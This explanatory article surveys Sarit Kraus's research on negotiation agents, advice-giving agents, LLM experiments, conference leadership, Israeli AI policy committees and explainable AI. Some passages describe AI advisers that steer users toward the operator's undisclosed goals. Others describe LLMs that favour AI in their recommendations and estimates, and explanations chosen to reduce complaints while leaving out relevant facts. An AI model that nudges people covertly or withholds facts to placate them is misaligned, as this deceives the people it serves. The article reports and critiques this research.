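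In tests with people in several settings, the QOAgent reached more agreements and achieved higher individual utility than its human counterparts. The two sides' combined utility was also higher than in negotiations between two people, so the agent wasn't just taking a larger share of the same total. But it could recognise only the types on its list, and it could perform worse when there were many possible offers. Lin and his colleagues also hadn't shown that it would do well against other programs, which it might meet in an open market.

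Kraus and Ron Katz took a different approach for situations like the ultimatum game, in which an agent meets a new person each time. If someone accepts 40 shekels, their agent records a success for that offer and every higher one, and if someone rejects 30, it records a failure for that offer and every lower one. It then lowers its next offer after an acceptance and raises it after a rejection. The agent earned more than people did on average. A later version kept separate records for men and women and earned more still, although this works only where men and women behave differently.

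Lin and Kraus looked for a shared reason why seven agents or families of agents, including Diplomat, the QOAgent and Katz and Kraus's program, had succeeded in tests with people. They found no feature that all of them shared. Several agents made some choices at random, which makes them harder to manipulate. Others made gradual concessions or kept a database of earlier negotiations. None used an equilibrium strategy. The comparison is useful to designers, but it can't show which features caused the good results because the agents played different games against different people.

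Many of these agents are meant to train people or help them make decisions, rather than replace them. Kraus coordinated LAW-TRAIN, a European project that developed a simulator for training teams of investigators in interrogation. It ran from 2015 to 2018, with ten partners and a budget of about €5.1 million.

### Advice from an agent with its own goals

People in a negotiation expect the other side to pursue its own interests. They may be less careful with a program that gives them advice or arguments, even though its goals can also differ from theirs.

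Kraus first studied persuasion between programs. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) presents a logical model of argument between self-interested agents. She turned to human partners in her European Research Council project, "Computers Arguing with People". Several of her doctoral students also worked on the topic. Noam Peled, whom she supervised with Kobi Gal, modelled how people and programs argue. Amos Azaria's 2015 thesis on automated persuasion won a dissertation award from IFAAMAS. Ariel Rosenfeld wrote his 2017 thesis on agents that give advice, then published a book with Kraus on predicting human decisions. Intel funded related work on supplying people with arguments during a discussion.

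Kraus also studied advice-giving agents with Azaria, Gal and Claudia Goldman, one of her former postdoctoral researchers. She lists a 2011–2013 grant on this problem, titled "Providing optimal recommendations according to the utility functions of the user and the operator".

An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A navigation program wants to reduce pollution, while the driver wants to get to work quickly:

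| Route | Minutes | Pollution | Chance the driver follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 10 | 100% |
| Main road | 34 | 6 | 80% |
| Back roads | 50 | 3 | 10% |

A driver who ignores the advice takes the motorway. If the program recommends the back roads, average pollution is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. If it recommends the main road, the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. So even a program meant only to reduce pollution should take the driver's preferences into account, which requires a model of how people respond to advice. These preferences matter even more over many trips, because a driver who gets bad advice may stop following it.

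But a compromise that serves the program's goal isn't necessarily what the driver would choose. The main road adds four minutes to each journey, and the driver can decide whether this is worthwhile only if they know that the program is designed to reduce pollution rather than find the fastest route.

More recent negotiation research raises the same issue. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues had 66 people negotiate with a humanoid robot that adjusted its demands to their facial expressions. When the robot kept learning each person's expressions, it achieved higher utility and people conceded more. People's own utility didn't change significantly, which doesn't rule out a small loss. In 2013, one of Kraus's master's students had used facial expressions to model people's strategic decisions.

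### Experiments on language models

Kraus's group now also runs experiments on LLMs. Benaya Trabelsi, one of her master's students, studies whether LLMs favour AI when they give advice. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible.

They first asked for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first in those, with an average position of 1.23. This doesn't establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The questions also asked for the current "top" or "best" options, which may favour a fashionable field.

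Next, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs from US government records. The researchers matched AI jobs with other jobs by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In a further test with 495 pairs, replacing an ordinary job title with its AI counterpart raised the estimate by 10.2%, with all other details unchanged. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

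The benchmark is the weak point because the records give the *prevailing wage*, the going rate for an occupation in an area, rather than what the employer actually pays. If AI specialists earn more than others in the same occupation, the prevailing wage won't fully reflect it, and an accurate salary estimate will look too high. The test does show that the title changes the estimate, but it's less clear how much of the change is an error.

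The third experiment avoids this problem by using the number of degrees and other qualifications that university programs awarded. The models overestimated this number by 28% more for AI programs than for similar computing programs. Among programs with a record from the previous year, the difference was about 15% and barely statistically significant. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models in both the salary and degree experiments. Trabelsi and his coauthors suggest that enthusiasm for AI in the training data may be one cause, but they didn't test this.

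Ido Aharon, another of Kraus's master's students, led a study of how to coordinate without communicating, a problem Kraus has worked on since the 1990s. When two people can win a prize by choosing the same number from 1 to 100, they do much better than chance because numbers such as 1, 50 and 100 stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured coordination as the probability that two random players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1. If ten players with four options split 7–1–1–1, the score is 4 × 42/90, or about 1.9.

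When told to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle. More reasoning didn't help. One model often produced a long argument and then chose the first item in a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to the human level or above it.

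Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players independently assign disks on a board to themselves or each other. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both receive a penalty. The researchers matched two versions of an OpenAI model with choices that students had made in an earlier study. The larger version earned 28.5 points on average, almost the same as the smaller one, but its human partners averaged 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller version's partners. Telling the larger version to be greedy lowered its score slightly, to 27.3. Recorded choices are a reasonable substitute for live opponents in this game because each player chooses without seeing the other's move, but they wouldn't be in a negotiation with several rounds.

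In a third test, models predicted where searchers would find missing hikers, using 65 real cases. Prompts about how lost people behave reduced the average error by only 11 metres at best. The reduction was larger, 170 metres out of about 2,580, when the hiker was found near a prominent feature such as a trail junction. But the researchers used the hiker's actual location to identify these cases, so a rescue team couldn't know in advance when to rely on the method.

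Jonathan Shaki, a doctoral student and coauthor of the pro-AI study, works on the cognitive and game-theoretic foundations of LLMs. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can apply simple logical relations to things they have never encountered. They added new symbols to two small models and trained only the numerical representations of those symbols. For example, a model might be trained on the statements that *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*, then tested on whether *a* is less than *c*.

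With only the minimum information needed to work out the answers, both models averaged 45% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing. With more varied examples, accuracy rose to 65% for Llama-3-8B and 60% for Mistral-7B. The models also did better when the two symbols were further apart in the order, even though a step-by-step proof would then be longer. People similarly compare 2 and 9 faster and more accurately than 5 and 6. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models may place the symbols on something like a fuzzy number line instead of following the chain of steps. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems.

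## What has she led, and what has she said in public about AI?

Kraus has helped decide what other researchers present and publish. Her biggest such role so far was program chair of IJCAI 2019, held in Macao from 10 to 16 August.

### Choosing the papers for IJCAI 2019

A program chair is responsible for a conference's scientific content, above all for deciding which papers are accepted. At a large AI conference, this means organising thousands of volunteer reviewers. Jérôme Lang and Jeffrey Rosenschein, who chaired IJCAI 2018, describe the process in the conference's *Preface* (2018). Almost every paper received four reviews, to which its authors could reply. The reviewers then discussed the paper and made a recommendation. Kraus was one of 50 area chairs that year, among nearly 3,000 people involved in reviewing.

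The following year she ran the whole process. Researchers submitted 4,752 papers, 37% more than the 3,470 submitted in 2018, according to IJCAI's press release *World leading Artificial Intelligence researchers meet to discuss future of AI* (2019). The conference accepted 850 of them, compared with 710 the year before, so the acceptance rate fell from 20.5% to 17.9%.

A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better papers, because the rate also falls when more people submit weak ones. Gams (2019), in *Report from IJCAI 2019, Top AI Conference for 50 years*, puts the committee at 2,700 members. If each paper again received four reviews, the committee had about 19,000 to write, or about seven per member. The conference held a panel on how to handle thousands of submissions and still get good reviews. Gams also counted 327 accepted papers from China, slightly more than from the European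 Union and the United States combined.

Thomas Eiter of the Vienna University of Technology was the conference chair. Under IJCAI's rules, the two chairs run the event with the head of local arrangements and two IJCAI officers, so Kraus was responsible for the papers but not for the whole conference.

The 2019 program had two special tracks, one on AI for improving human well-being and the other on understanding intelligence and human-level AI "in the New Machine Learning era". In the press release, Kraus said the conference would give special attention to how AI can improve people's lives and whether machine learning can produce human-level AI, but she didn't predict an answer to either question. She added that "we shall see whether humans can still play Angry Birds better than machines".

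IJCAI's call for papers for the well-being track went further, inviting work on health, poverty and climate change. It also included a question about whether such applications need standards and safeguards, and a prediction that AI will make people's lives better in the long term. But Carla Gomes and Jonathan Schaeffer chaired that track, so the call isn't good evidence of what Kraus thinks.

### Other offices

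Kraus lists many other conference and editorial posts in her CV. The main ones are:

| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Program co-chair of the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS), Boston |
| 2000–2012, 2014–2020 | Board of directors of IFAAMAS |
| 2002–2020 | Associate editor, *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2004–2008 | Associate editor, *Artificial Intelligence* |
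| 2005 | General co-chair of AAMAS, Utrecht |
| Since 2015 | Associate editor, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |

She has served on the editorial board of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* since 1998, and she helped lead five Bar-Ilan symposia on the foundations of AI between 1993 and 2009.

Kraus will be conference chair of IJCAI 2027. According to IJCAI's *Future Conferences*, the event will take place in Kyoto, Japan, from 7 to 13 August 2027 and in Hengqin, China, from 15 to 17 August. Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will be program chair.

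### Advising the Israeli government

Kraus has served on two national committees on AI. The first began work in February 2020 under Orna Berry. The State Comptroller of Israel says its task was to assess whether the government needed to intervene to speed up progress in AI and data science. The committee had to look at trained people, physical infrastructure, access to databases and the transfer of knowledge from universities to industry.

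In its report, posted online by the Israel Innovation Authority (2023), the committee warned that without a clear government strategy for opening up data to researchers, Israel would damage even the areas where it had done well. It also cited a ranking of governments' readiness for AI that placed Israel 20th in the world. The committee published its findings in December 2020, and the government approved its recommendations in August 2021, with about 550 million shekels for a first phase until 2023.

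The second committee was smaller and its proposals were far more expensive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu convened it in April 2025 under Yaakov Nagel, a former national security adviser. As JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee* reports, he wanted a plan to accelerate AI in Israel and a proposal for a new agency in his office. The committee submitted its report on 4 August 2025 and recommended spending 25 billion shekels over five years. The Jerusalem Post and CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu* list the main items:

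- 18 billion shekels for 60,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and for data centres to house them
- a national language model for Hebrew
- tax breaks for AI workers and investors
- an AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office, with 25 staff earning up to 90,000 shekels a month

Other money was for bringing Israeli researchers home and for training in high schools and the army.

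The plan met strong criticism. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reports complaints about the committee's membership. Kraus and Shmuel Peleg of the Hebrew University were the two computer science professors, and most of the other members were former army and intelligence officers. Critics wanted people from government ministries, the technology industry and public policy as well. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, feared that the committee had pursued status symbols instead of steps that would advance the field.

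The high salaries matter little to the budget, though they are easy to criticize. Even at the top rate, 25 people would cost 27 million shekels a year, about half a percent of the plan's average annual spending. Processors account for 72% of the spending. To justify buying them, the committee needed to show how much Israeli researchers and companies would use them and why buying was better than renting. CTech reports that critics found no such cost-benefit analysis.

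The government has since chosen a smaller program. In October 2025 it announced an AI directorate, whose first plan focuses on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* criticizes the plan for avoiding most of the big questions.

Kraus's own papers and talks are a better guide to her views than either committee's recommendations. Committee members compromise, and she may have supported some proposals and opposed others.

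### What should a program explain?

Kraus has argued that AI systems should explain decisions that affect several people at once. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues set out a research agenda on the subject in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019), which they presented at the 2020 AAAI conference.

Most research on explainable AI deals with programs whose goal everyone knows. If a program classifies X-rays, for instance, the patient and the doctor both want it to be accurate. But when a program divides work or shares out taxis, each person knows only their own preferences. They can't easily tell what the program's goal was, or whether the result was fair to them.

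In one of the paper's examples, a ride-sharing program puts Bob in a taxi with Alice. He is upset because she gets out first. The program could tell him that her stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, or that sharing saves him $10. It could also tell him that Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would otherwise be late. This might satisfy Bob best, but it would reveal personal information about Alice.

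A second example shows how hard it can be to avoid this. Alice and Bob each have to teach for four hours in the same classroom. Alice can work between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., and Bob between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. Both would rather not start before 10, and Bob would like to finish by 3. The program gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, which is the only possible schedule if each teaches in one unbroken block. Bob has to stay until 4 because Alice can't teach after 2. The program could refer to "another teacher", but Bob would know that meant Alice, since there are only two teachers. Kraus and her coauthors ask whether the right explanation depends on whether the two are friends.

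The authors want explanations to increase people's satisfaction with a decision, whereas earlier work mostly tried to increase trust in the program. They propose that the program first generate several possible explanations, then use a model of the person to select the one likely to satisfy that person most. They also suggest letting people ask questions, so that the explanation becomes a dialogue.

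Satisfaction is a risky goal, however, because a company could use the same procedure to find the true statement that best stops customers from complaining, and leave out the fact that would have justified a complaint. The authors assume that explanations will be true, and they list truthfulness and the ethics of concealing information as problems to study, but don't solve them. A person who wants to challenge a decision needs the relevant facts, even when those facts make them less satisfied.

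The paper also cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to "meaningful information of the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, her slides for a keynote in France, Kraus (2023) lists compliance with this rule as one reason to provide explanations. She doesn't say there whether governments should regulate AI more or less.

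### Do explanations work?

By the time of that keynote, Kraus had results from experiments with people. She co-wrote *Contrastive Explanations of Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Pozanco, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a way to answer questions such as "Why am I not sitting with Noam?" The program adds the person's wish as a requirement, solves the problem again and reports what would get worse.

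The team tested this with 208 people on four tasks: seating wedding guests, packing a container, assigning jobs and planning delivery routes. Participants rated a solution and their desire to complain, read an explanation, then rated both again. For the wedding, the short explanation was only that total friendship at the tables would decrease. The detailed one included the size of the decrease and which guests would gain or lose. Both kinds raised satisfaction and reduced the desire to complain. An apology that "this is what the algorithm generated" made no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from reading a message or answering the questions twice. The detailed explanations were significantly better than the short ones only for jobs and delivery routes.

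In another experiment, with 57 people, an automated mediator proposed where a shared bus should stop or how to divide an inheritance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the proposal and less likely to make a counteroffer.

These results puzzled Kraus, because a sentence like "total friendship will decrease" costs nothing to send and people can't easily check it. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. In work that was still in progress in 2023, she suggested that explanations change how people think about fairness. One version of her model adds this term to a person's utility:

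α(*g* − *E*(*b*)) / (*σ*(*b*) + 1)

Here *g* is the level of fairness the person adopts, *E*(*b*) is the level they believe is the norm, *σ*(*b*) is presumably their uncertainty about that norm, and α is how much they care. Suppose someone gives away 30 of 100 shekels and believes that the norm is 50. With *σ*(*b*) = 9 and α = 1, the term is −20/10 = −2. If an explanation convinces them that 30 is normal, the term rises to 0, even though they give away the same amount. This could explain why a short message has an effect, but a false message would raise the term just as much if the person believed it.

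For this reason, it is useful to test whether people understand a decision as well as whether they like it. Kraus did this with Kayla Boggess and Lu Feng of the University of Virginia. They showed 88 people a plan for a team of rescue robots, an alternative plan and an explanation, then asked whether the alternative was feasible. An explanation might state that one robot needs another's help to rescue a victim. On average, participants answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an earlier method. If they had only two answers to choose from, guessing would have averaged 2, so the new explanations still did well, but the older ones may have misled people.

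### Talks, interviews and language models

Kraus often speaks to audiences outside her specialty. She gave Oxford's Strachey Lecture in 2017 and keynotes at IJCAI 2023 and AAAI 2024. In 2013 she spoke at a TED-style forum at IDC, an Israeli college. *Interview with Professor Sarit Kraus* (Bulling, 2014) appeared in the German journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*. Kraus had served on the committee for interviewer Nils Bulling's doctoral thesis, which was about the abilities of rational agents.

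In Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025), a discussion among five researchers, Kraus said she thought people building LLM agents were "wasting some time" by ignoring earlier research. She had heard of a new paper that reinvented Contract Nets, a method from 1980 in which one program announces a task and others bid to do it. She also compared today's practice of dividing work among LLM sub-agents with the modules of Diplomat, her program for playing the game Diplomacy.

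Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University questioned whether most of these systems are agents. He argued that engineers often link several calls to a language model because one call can't handle the whole job, and that the result has no more autonomy than any other computer program. If he is right, research on negotiation and teamwork has less to offer these systems than Kraus suggested. That research becomes more relevant when the programs have different owners or goals.

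Kraus was enthusiastic about the models themselves. She said that LLMs had "solved the language issue" for her work on agents that deal with people. She thought they still needed strategy and decision-making, which they could get by using algorithms from multi-agent research as tools. The mismatch between Cicero's messages and its moves suggests that connecting language to strategy is itself a hard problem. Models have improved quickly since she spoke in August 2025, so they may now need less help with strategy.

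Kraus takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI in this discussion, the 2019 press release, or her paper and slides on explanation.
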